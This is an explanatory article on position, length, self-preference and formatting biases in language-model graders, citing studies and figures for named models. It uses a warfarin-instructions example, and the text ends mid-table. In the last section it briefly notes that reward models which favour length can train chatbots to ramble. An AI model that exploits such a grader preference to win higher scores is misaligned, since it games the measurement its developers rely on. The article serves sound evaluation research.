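# Position, length and self-preference bias in language-model graders, and how much blinded human review they need

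## What is a model-based grader, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A model-based grader is a language model that scores, ranks or checks text, such as a student's essay, a chatbot's answer or a summary of a medical visit. The text may be written by a person or a language model. Most graders are general-purpose models that follow written instructions (a prompt) describing what to look for, but some have had extra training for grading. Researchers also call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, and use "judge" and "grader" interchangeably.

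People use model-based graders because expert readers are slow and expensive. RAND, the American policy research organisation, cites both constraints. It has compared five ways of getting a model to score text against written criteria, using four collections that experts had already graded, including persuasive essays. Models are cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders with list prices between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens in April 2026 (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, reading a thousand documents of a thousand tokens each costs at most about $5, before any charge for the instructions and the written verdicts.

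Software companies use language models to grade their own products. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing assistant, moved from manual grading to language-model graders, with criteria set by its product team and periodic calibration by people. According to the guide, a program that checks for an exact answer is fast and reproducible but rejects good answers in an unexpected form. A language model can handle open-ended text, but its verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint work by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, describes automated grading, often by a language model, as "increasingly central" to measuring what AI systems can do. It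 advises evaluators to validate the scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### How the practice began

In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace automatic scoring of text back through measures such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which count the words a text shares with a reference text. Counting shared words takes almost no computation, but it works badly on open questions, where two good answers may have hardly any phrases in common.

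This problem became pressing in early 2023, as chat assistants multiplied. Users clearly preferred assistants tuned on human feedback to the raw models underneath, but standard multiple-choice tests barely distinguished the two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described asking people as "exceptionally slow and costly". Several groups were already trying GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of human raters, and some of the same researchers had done so in a blog post that March. According to the paper, nobody had yet studied the method systematically.

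"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, then 58 people, mostly graduate students, and several language models compared pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time when both picked a winner, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fell to 66% and 63%.

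Language-model grading was adopted quickly, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) described it as standard practice in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues had already named three biases in the method. A grader has position bias if its verdict depends on where a text or an answer option appears in the prompt. It has length bias, which Zheng and colleagues called "verbosity bias", if it favours longer text more than the content justifies. It has self-preference bias, which they called "self-enhancement bias", if it unduly favours text written by itself or by a model of its family. They said they had too little data to establish self-preference bias.

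### One example in three formats

Which of these biases can distort the result depends on what the grader is given. Li and colleagues represent a grader as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), that turns n candidate texts into a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. Grading is pointwise with one candidate and pairwise with two.

Suppose a doctor has ordered warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 5 mg once a day, with a blood test after one week. Two models each write instructions for the patient.

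> **Text A.** Take one 5 mg warfarin tablet each evening. Have your blood tested in one week.
>
> **Text B.** Warfarin helps to prevent blood clots. Take one 5 mg warfarin tablet every morning and every evening. Please remember to have your blood tested in one week, so that the clinic can check that the dose is right for you.

Text B is friendlier and explains more. It also doubles the dose.

In **pairwise grading**, the grader receives the doctor's order and both texts, and picks the better text or declares a tie. It should pick A. All three biases can affect the choice, because one text has to come first, one is usually longer, and the grader may have written one of them. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt told the grader to disregard order and length, but their tests still found both biases. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference is also strongest in this format, and suspect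 that a model recognises its own text more easily when it appears beside another model's.

**Pointwise grading** puts one text in the prompt and asks for a score, say from 1 to 10. Text B might get an 8 from a grader that overlooked the second tablet and a 2 from one that noticed it. With only one text in the prompt, the usual position bias cannot arise, but length and authorship can still push the score up. Position can still matter if the prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each, because the grader is then in effect answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that some models choose the option at the top of such a list too often, while others lean towards the bottom.

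**Rubric grading** replaces the overall score with a list of criteria, and the grader decides whether the text meets each one. A rubric for the warfarin instructions might have three criteria: the text gives the tablet strength as 5 mg, tells the patient to take one tablet a day, and mentions the blood test. Text B doubles the dose, so it meets two of the three. Unless the criteria have different weights, that error counts no more than leaving out the blood test would have.

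Yes-or-no criteria remove the need to compare texts or decide what a "7" means, but they don't remove self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found it even where a computer program could verify every criterion, and to about the same extent as in pointwise grading. Xu and colleagues showed that changing the order of the criteria can also shift the scores when one prompt asks about several at once. Rubrics probably reduce length bias but don't eliminate it, since a longer text still gives a lenient grader more passages to accept as meeting a criterion.

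### Random error and bias

The same grader may give Text B a different score on a second run. Language models choose their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Norman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. This variation is random error, which has no direction, whereas bias shifts scores one way. If a text deserves a 5, then the scores 4, 6, 5 and 5 show random error around the right answer. Four scores of 7 show bias without random error, and 6, 8, 7 and 7 show both.

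Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not bias. If runs are independent, averaging four of them halves the typical random error, but a grader that adds two points to every long text will add them on every run. Random error still matters when a single document is at stake. If a grader detects the doubled dose on seven runs out of ten, and the clinic runs it once, the mistake has a 30% chance of getting through.

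To call a grader's preference a bias, one also needs some idea of what the text deserved. Position bias can be identified without judging the texts, because their order has nothing to do with their merit, and a verdict that systematically follows the order must be wrong some of the time. Length and self-preference bias are harder to identify, because a longer answer may contain more that the reader needs, and a strong model may prefer its own answer because it really is better. To measure self-preference, Pombal and colleagues take work that is known to fail and measure how often the grader passes it. They compare the rate for the grader's own work with the rate for work by unrelated models, since some graders are lenient with everyone.

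Checking only whether a grader repeats its verdicts does not reveal these biases. A grader that always picked whichever text came first would return the same verdict every time it was given the same prompt, without comparing the texts at all. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in a real model. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave more consistent verdicts across repeated runs than any other grader they tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect. Yet when they showed it each pair of texts in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, against the 50% expected of an unbiased grader. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made GPT-4 more consistent by adding worked examples to its prompt, but cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

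Some reliability statistics depend more on the texts being graded than on the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, which test designers use to check how consistent an exam's items are with one another. KR-20 was 0.52 for a model's verdicts on one collection of texts. It would also have been 0.52 for a grader that made no errors, because the collection largely fixes the value.

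Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a grader that is only stable to a thermometer welded to one reading. They argue that a grader should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the text's merit and change it when even a small edit does. They tested seven graders on scientific claims, some of which they had edited to go further than the evidence. With the graders set to comparable levels of stability, they kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A grader that passes every text would have no position, length or self-preference bias and would score perfectly on the first measure, but it would score zero on the second.

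### Critical errors and the two piles

A grader that passes everything is useless for finding critical errors. A critical error, such as the extra warfarin tablet, is one that could change a consequential decision or cause serious harm if it stayed in the document. A misspelling of "clinic" would not count.

An organisation with more documents than its staff can read may use a grader's score as a triage score, to decide which documents a person reviews. The grader flags some documents for review (the flagged pile) and lets the rest through (the passed pile). For example, if 20 of 1,000 documents contain a critical error, a grader might flag 10 of those 20 along with 10 sound documents.

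| | Critical error | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of documents with a critical error that the grader flags, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The miss rate is the share of those 20 that it passes, also 50%, and the two rates always add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that it flags, here 10 out of 980, or about 1%. A small sample of the passed documents will usually look clean, because only about one in a hundred has a critical error, even though the grader passed half of the documents with critical errors.

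### What an agreement figure leaves out

People usually vouch for a grader by reporting how often it agrees with human experts. The grader in the table is right about 980 of 1,000 documents, or 98%. A grader that passes every document would also be right 98% of the time, because 980 of the documents are sound, but it would miss all 20 unsound ones.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is meant to expose this kind of empty agreement. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

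κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that passes everything has a pₒ of 0.98. It labels 100% of documents "sound", and 98% are sound, so pₑ is 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 0.98. The numerator is zero, so kappa is zero. The grader in the table flags 2% of documents, and 2% have a critical error, so pₑ is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

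Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference on ordinary benchmarks too. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement can correspond to a kappa near 0.48. But kappa also has a limitation, which two more imaginary graders illustrate.

| What the grader flags | Agreement | Kappa | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 98% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 critical, 10 sound | 98% | 0.49 | 50% | 1% |
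| 20 critical, 20 sound | 98% | 0.66 | 100% | 2% |
| 20 critical, 39 sound | 96.1% | 0.49 | 100% | 4% |

Three of these graders agree with the truth equally often, but they catch none, half and all of the critical errors. Kappa differs among those three but is the same for the second and the fourth, because it counts a missed overdose and a needless second reading alike as disagreements. The fourth grader has the lowest agreement in the table, yet a clinic with time to read 59 documents would be far safer with it than with the second, which leaves ten critical errors among the documents it passes. We can therefore learn very little about critical errors from an agreement figure alone. To judge a grader's use for triage, we need its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

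## Does the order of presentation change the verdict?

To test for position bias, researchers show a grader the same two texts twice, swapping their order the second time. With the warfarin instructions, a sound grader would pick Text A both times, while a grader with position bias might pick whichever text comes first.

### Two measures of the same bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two texts swap places. It measures how often order matters, but not which position benefits. To find that out, researchers pool the verdicts from both orders and calculate how often the text shown first wins. Each text in a pair is shown first once, so this share would be one half without position bias. Position bias is the distance between the actual share and one half, and ranges from 0 to 0.5.

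Suppose three graders each judge 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed, which makes 200 verdicts per grader. Each grader keeps its verdict on 80 pairs and flips on the other 20.

| | First place both times | Second place both times | Flip rate | First-place wins | Position bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Grader 1** | 10 pairs | 10 pairs | 20% | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| **Grader 2** | 15 pairs | 5 pairs | 20% | 110 of 200 | 0.05 |
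| **Grader 3** | 20 pairs | 0 pairs | 20% | 120 of 200 | 0.10 |

Swapping the texts changed Grader 1's verdict on a fifth of the pairs, but its position bias is zero because those verdicts favored the first position as often as the second. In general, if a grader picks whichever text comes first in both orders on a share *f* of the pairs, and whichever comes second in both orders on a share *s*, its flip rate is *f* + *s* and its position bias is |*f* − *s*| / 2. Without ties, position bias therefore cannot exceed half the flip rate.

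Some flips are random error, so a flip rate is easier to interpret alongside how often the grader gives the same verdict when the order doesn't change.

### Early findings and the role of the quality gap

In 2023, *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, and the MT-Bench paper, by Zheng and colleagues, drew attention to this problem. Zheng and colleagues suggested judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. According to Norman and colleagues, earlier research found that swapping the order changed the verdict in 25% to 50% of cases.

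*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined position bias on a much larger scale. The study collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 graders on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark for software development. About 40 models had written the answers. Chance could not explain the position bias, which varied considerably in size between graders and between tasks. The gap in quality between the two answers influenced it strongly, and the length of the material in the prompt only weakly.

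A formula from Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, helps to explain why the quality gap would matter. Let θ stand for how strongly a grader prefers Text A on its merits, and β for its pull towards whichever text comes first. Leaving ties aside, the logarithm of the odds that it picks A over B is

- 2θ + 2β when A comes first
- 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

A grader with β = 0.5 that finds the two texts equally good (θ = 0) picks whichever comes first 73% of the time. If it strongly prefers A (θ = 2), it picks A 99% of the time when A comes first and 95% when A comes second. The position bias is equally strong in both cases, but it changes many verdicts only when the grader finds the texts about equally good. The model assumes that β is the same for every pair, which may not be true of real graders.

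Testing one order is not enough because it gives only the sum of θ and β, so a preference for A could come from its merits or its position. With both orders, subtracting one line of the formula from the other isolates β.

### Twenty-one graders in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2026, with graders from nine providers. The newest dated from March of that year. They used three benchmarks:

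- **MT-Bench**, with 2,391 comparisons that people had labelled by preference
- **JudgeBench**, with 350 pairs labelled by which answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding
- **RewardBench**, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

In all, they collected about 541,000 judgements over 118 runs at temperature 0. They measured position bias for all 21 graders on MT-Bench, and flip rates for 17 of them on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

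Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and 17 of the 21 graders scored below 0.06. Larger, more expensive models were not always less biased. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013, but Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had predicted that three models designed to reason before answering would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, the researchers had switched off or shortened the reasoning step to keep the graders comparable, so these three might do better in normal use.

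The table shows nine of the graders, ordered by flip rate on JudgeBench. Repeatability is agreement between runs with the same prompt, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Grader | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
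| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 0.935 | 16.4% | 0.653 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.954 | 25.3% | 0.283 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 0.959 | 38.0% | 0.325 |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed their verdicts about equally often on MT-Bench when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, only 0.5% of Qwen's verdicts differed from its majority verdict, so nearly all its flips must come from the swap. The figure for MiniMax was 5.7%, so some of its flips would have happened without the swap. MiniMax's position bias of 0.020 suggests that some of its flips favored the first answer and others the second.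 Like Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash combined high repeatability with strong position bias, ranking second to Qwen on both.

The largest position-bias figures may be too high. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen's flip rate is 18.9%, which would limit its bias to about 0.095, half the value in the table. Nine of the 17 graders exceed their limits. But MT-Bench allows ties, and the paper's definition of position bias doesn't mention them. If ties stay in the total and a grader declares many of them, the first text wins less than half the time even if order has no effect, which would look like position bias. Qwen's preference for one place could then be much weaker than 69% to 31%. The flip rates avoid this problem, and swapping the texts still changed almost one in five of Qwen's verdicts.

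Flip rates averaged 17% on JudgeBench and 10% on MT-Bench, and 13 of the 17 graders flipped more often on JudgeBench. This need not conflict with the finding of Shi and colleagues, because even a large quality gap, such as that between a correct answer and a wrong one, can only steady a grader that detects it. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini were poor at identifying the correct answer, and they flipped on 25% to 38% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified it and flipped on about 2%. Similarly, a grader that overlooked the second tablet in the warfarin instructions might rate the two texts about equally, and their order could then decide which one the patient received.

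Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed these differences in position bias. On MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them 82.9% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 81.0%, although their position-bias scores were at opposite ends of the range. Kappa also varied little on MT-Bench, from 0.376 to 0.511, but ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The rankings differed too, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

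Chance agreement cannot explain all of the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. The best grader by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. If the three labels (first, second and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from disagreement over ties, because the agreement percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to about 67% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

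### Why other studies found almost none, or far more

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues that shares the title), calls position bias negligible in current models. When five graders compared identical answers, the first and second positions' shares of wins differed by at most 0.04, or two pairs in 50. Soumik suggests that better training has reduced the bias since the early studies. Yet Norman and colleagues included all five graders among the 21 they tested, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flipped its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was swapped.

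Zhang and colleagues found far more position bias than either. They showed three graders 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders. The two summaries in each pair covered the same news article. The graders had to answer with a single letter indicating the first summary, the second or a tie.

| Grader | First place both times | Second place both times | Other changes of verdict | Flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
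| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 91% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever was shown first on only one. That is a position bias of about 0.4, counting a tie as half a win for each position. On MT-Bench, the same model had a position bias of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12%. GPT-4o-mini also did worse on summaries, with a flip rate of 33% compared with 13% on MT-Bench.

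These results are easier to reconcile given how close the pairs were and how often the graders declared ties. A grader forced to choose between identical answers would have only their position to go on, but Soumik allowed ties, and a tie is the obvious verdict on two copies of the same text. Zhang and colleagues' full model has a third term, τ, for the pull towards a tie. If the earlier grader with β = 0.5 has to choose between two equal texts, it picks the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, a difference of 0.46. If it may declare a tie and τ is 3, it does so 90% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.05. A score near zero on identical texts can therefore hide a position bias that would reappear on texts that are equally good but not obviously so.

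All three studies allowed ties on the tasks in question, and position bias still appeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 could have declared a tie on every pair of summaries but mostly chose the second one. The summaries differed in wording, so a tie was less obvious than with identical answers, but many of the pairs seem to have been close, or at least open to dispute. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the summaries, and the majority verdict of the other raters predicted an expert's verdict only 45% of the time.

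The task and the prompt may also have contributed. A grader has to check a summary against an article, whereas most MT-Bench answers respond to a short question. Asking for a single letter also prevents the grader from comparing the texts in writing before it decides. Zhang and colleagues ran only GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench, so we cannot separate these causes for Claude Haiku 4.5 from their results.

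An organisation that compares summaries should therefore not rely on a low position-bias figure from MT-Bench. It can measure the bias itself by swapping the order on a sample of its own pairs, with its own prompt, which takes one extra call per pair. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) run every pair in both orders and average the results. With single-letter verdicts, however, this would leave Claude Haiku 4.5 without a winner on about four in five of the summary pairs.

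### Order effects with only one text

In pointwise grading, the grader sees only one text, but the prompt may still contain a list of scores or criteria. Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. Each prompt described every score on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers arranged the descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. If order had no effect, a grader would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

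On news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Since all six models received the same prompts, the direction of the bias must depend on the model, and no single ordering of the scale would suit them all.

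Shortening the scale did not remove the bias. Most of the graders were least biased with three or five options and more biased with two or nine. With two options, Gemma 3 27B's choices differed from an even split by about nine percentage points on average, equivalent to choosing one position 59% of the time. Bias on two-point scales matters for rubrics, which often ask yes-or-no questions. However, Xu and colleagues made their two-point scale by keeping two of the five descriptions, which is not quite the same as asking whether a text meets a criterion.

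The order of the criteria also affected the scores. In a second experiment, the researchers asked for scores on several criteria in one prompt, six for short stories and four for summaries, and rotated the list. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. The average score for a criterion typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions. The largest difference was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. If a clinic passes every document that scores 4 or more, reordering the criteria could change whether some documents pass.

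Differences of this size can change which text ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, once with the score descriptions in the usual order and once with the scores averaged over all ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the grader and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased of the six graders, it changed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because two or more of the four answers will often share the top score on a five-point scale, and averaging over ten orders separates them.

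An error also has a position within its document. In a long discharge letter, the second warfarin tablet might appear in the opening summary or in a medication list on the last page. Norman and colleagues moved whole texts, and Xu and colleagues moved scores and criteria, so their results don't show whether a grader would miss the error more often in one place than another. A direct test would insert the same wrong dose at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical letters and compare the detection rates.

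## Do graders reward length?

A preference for longer text is a bias only if the extra words don't make the text better. In the warfarin example, Text B explains why the patient needs a blood test, which some patients would be glad to know. If Text B gave the correct dose, a doctor might well choose it over Text A.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers use correlation, padding and truncation.

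### Correlation, padding and truncation

The easiest method is to take verdicts on many ordinary pairs of texts and calculate the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. A correlation of 0 means the two have no linear relationship, and 1 is the maximum. The texts are realistic, but the longer ones may also be better, so a positive correlation does not prove bias.

Knowing which answer in each pair is better allows a closer comparison. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of graders that assess answers about images, defines length bias as a grader's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A grader that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would have a length bias of 0.20.

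Researchers get more control with padding, in which a language model rewrites a text at greater length without adding information. A grader that judges only content should then rate the two versions equally. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the longer text wins minus the share in which the shorter text wins, so it runs from −1 to +1. A preference for either version may not be due to length alone, because padding that adds no information may still make a text clearer or worse to read.

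In a truncation test, researchers cut off part of a complete answer, and the grader should prefer the complete version. This test alone cannot reveal a preference for length, as four imaginary graders show.

| Imaginary grader | Score on padded pairs | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always picks the longer text | +1 | 100% |
| Always picks the shorter text | −1 | 0% |
| Picks at random | 0 | 50% |
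| Considers only content | 0 | 100% |

A grader that always picks the longer text does as well on truncated pairs as one that judges only content, so only the padded pairs distinguish them. The truncated pairs are still useful because they distinguish a grader that recognizes padding from one that picks at random.

### Five graders on controlled pairs

Soumik tested the five graders whose position bias appeared negligible, using padded and truncated answers. For the padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers averaging 64 words to 50 questions, then wrote expanded versions averaging 178 words. The questions covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. For the 25 truncated pairs, Soumik cut answers averaging 485 words to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence.

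The table shows the results with a simple prompt. It also includes Soumik's test of formatting and the correlations that Norman and colleagues measured for the same five models on MT-Bench.

| Grader | Padded pairs | Truncated pairs | Markdown over prose | Length correlation, MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
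| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models tended to choose the longer text even though the extra length was supposed to add nothing. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text. All five nearly always recognised the complete answer when part of the other was missing. However, the cuts removed more than half of each answer, which a grader could notice without reading closely. Noticing that one warning was missing from a discharge letter would be much harder.

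With 50 padded pairs and few ties, chance could move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is borderline, and Claude's −0.12 amounts to six pairs, which is too few to establish a preference for brevity.

The order of the texts could also have affected these scores. Soumik showed each pair in only one order, and the longer text came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs. A grader that always picked the first text, regardless of length, would have scored +0.36 on the padded pairs and 100% on the truncated pairs, where the complete answer always came first.

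Another of Soumik's runs largely removes this worry. It used a more elaborate prompt, showed every pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. A grader that chose only by position would have scored zero on padded pairs, but Llama scored +0.56, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.36 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.32. Accuracy on truncated pairs stayed between 88% and 100%.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the longer text in that run, at +0.28 and +0.14. Asking for step-by-step reasoning seems to explain part of the change, since that request alone moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06. So the direction of a model's length bias may depend on the prompt.

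In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which text was longer, so the figures measure a preference for longer text, which was not always the padded text. An earlier calculation had confused a text's length with its place in the prompt. One of the paper's summary claims, that all five graders preferred concise text, appears to come from that earlier calculation and contradicts the corrected figures.

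Soumik argues that the high accuracy on truncated pairs shows that the preference for padded text isn't purely about length. This doesn't follow, because an imaginary grader that always picked the longer text would also score 100% on those pairs. Better evidence is that no grader came close to +1 on the padded pairs, and that Llama chose the shorter, incomplete answer in three of the 25 truncated pairs.

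### Formatting mattered more than length for most graders

Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which uses typed symbols to produce headings, bullet points and bold type. The graders saw each of the 50 pairs in both orders. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown, and markdown had a larger effect than length on every grader except Llama. Claude Sonnet 4, which didn't reward padding under the simple prompt, scored +0.68 for markdown.

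The preference for markdown depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may help people read a technical answer, in which case some of this preference is deserved.

To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik excluded a third reader who had chosen the first response every time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, close to the human readers' 57%.

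The human check had only two readers, and one of them had designed the experiment. Soumik estimates that the human figure could be off by 13 points in either direction. That margin casts doubt on Llama's 17-point excess but little on Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40-point excess. The padded pairs had no human check, so we don't know whether people would also have preferred some of the longer versions.

Longer answers often have more headings and lists, so researchers who measure only length may attribute a grader's preference to length when it is partly a preference for formatting.

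### Why a correlation near zero settles little

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between length difference and verdict for all 21 of their graders on MT-Bench. Every correlation was below 0.011, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, and that people checking a grader under a standard pairwise prompt no longer need to make length bias a priority. They add that they tested only one prompt and one measure of length, and do not claim that the bias has gone.

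The same five models ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 on Soumik's padded pairs, yet their correlations here are all close to zero. The correlations don't distinguish Llama, which had the strongest preference for longer text on the padded pairs, from Claude, which had a slight preference for shorter text. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move a correlation by 0.01 to 0.02, so the differences between the 21 figures mean very little.

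A grader can favor longer texts even when its choices barely correlate with length, because most collections mix close pairs with clear ones. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs contain equally good texts and the other 80 have a clear winner. The grader picks the longer text in all 20 close pairs and the better text in all 80 clear ones. If the better text is also the longer one in 30 of the 80, the grader picks the longer text in 50 of the 100 pairs, so the correlation is about zero despite its preference for length in close pairs.

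This may not explain Llama's results. People called about a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample ties. If Llama favoured the longer text in those pairs as strongly as it did in the padded ones, and length made no difference in the rest, the correlation would be roughly 0.11, a hundred times what Norman and colleagues found. The shorter text would have to win about 57% of the remaining pairs to cancel that out, which is possible but would be odd if longer answers are usually more informative.

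Other differences between the studies probably matter too. They used different prompts, and graders may favor padded text for reasons that don't apply to ordinary long answers. The correlation also gives extra weight to pairs with a very large difference in length, where the longer answer may ramble. The two results remain hard to reconcile, but the padded pairs test more directly whether a grader prefers the longer of two equally good texts.

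In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, graders tended to favour the more informative answer even when it was wrong. The original mix of pairs hid this problem because the less informative answer was correct in only 32% of them, so the graders' preference usually led them to the right answer and they were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance.

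### Padding an answer that is right or wrong

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which one was wrong, so it mattered less whether padding improves a text. A reward model is a grader trained to give a single answer a numerical score, and developers use those scores to train chatbots. If the reward model rewards length, the chatbot can learn to ramble.

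For each school mathematics problem, a small model produced an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose version of the correct answer. The verbose answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones and 184 for the incorrect ones. The table shows how often each reward model scored each version of the correct answer above the incorrect answer. Without length bias, the two columns would match.

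| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Difference |
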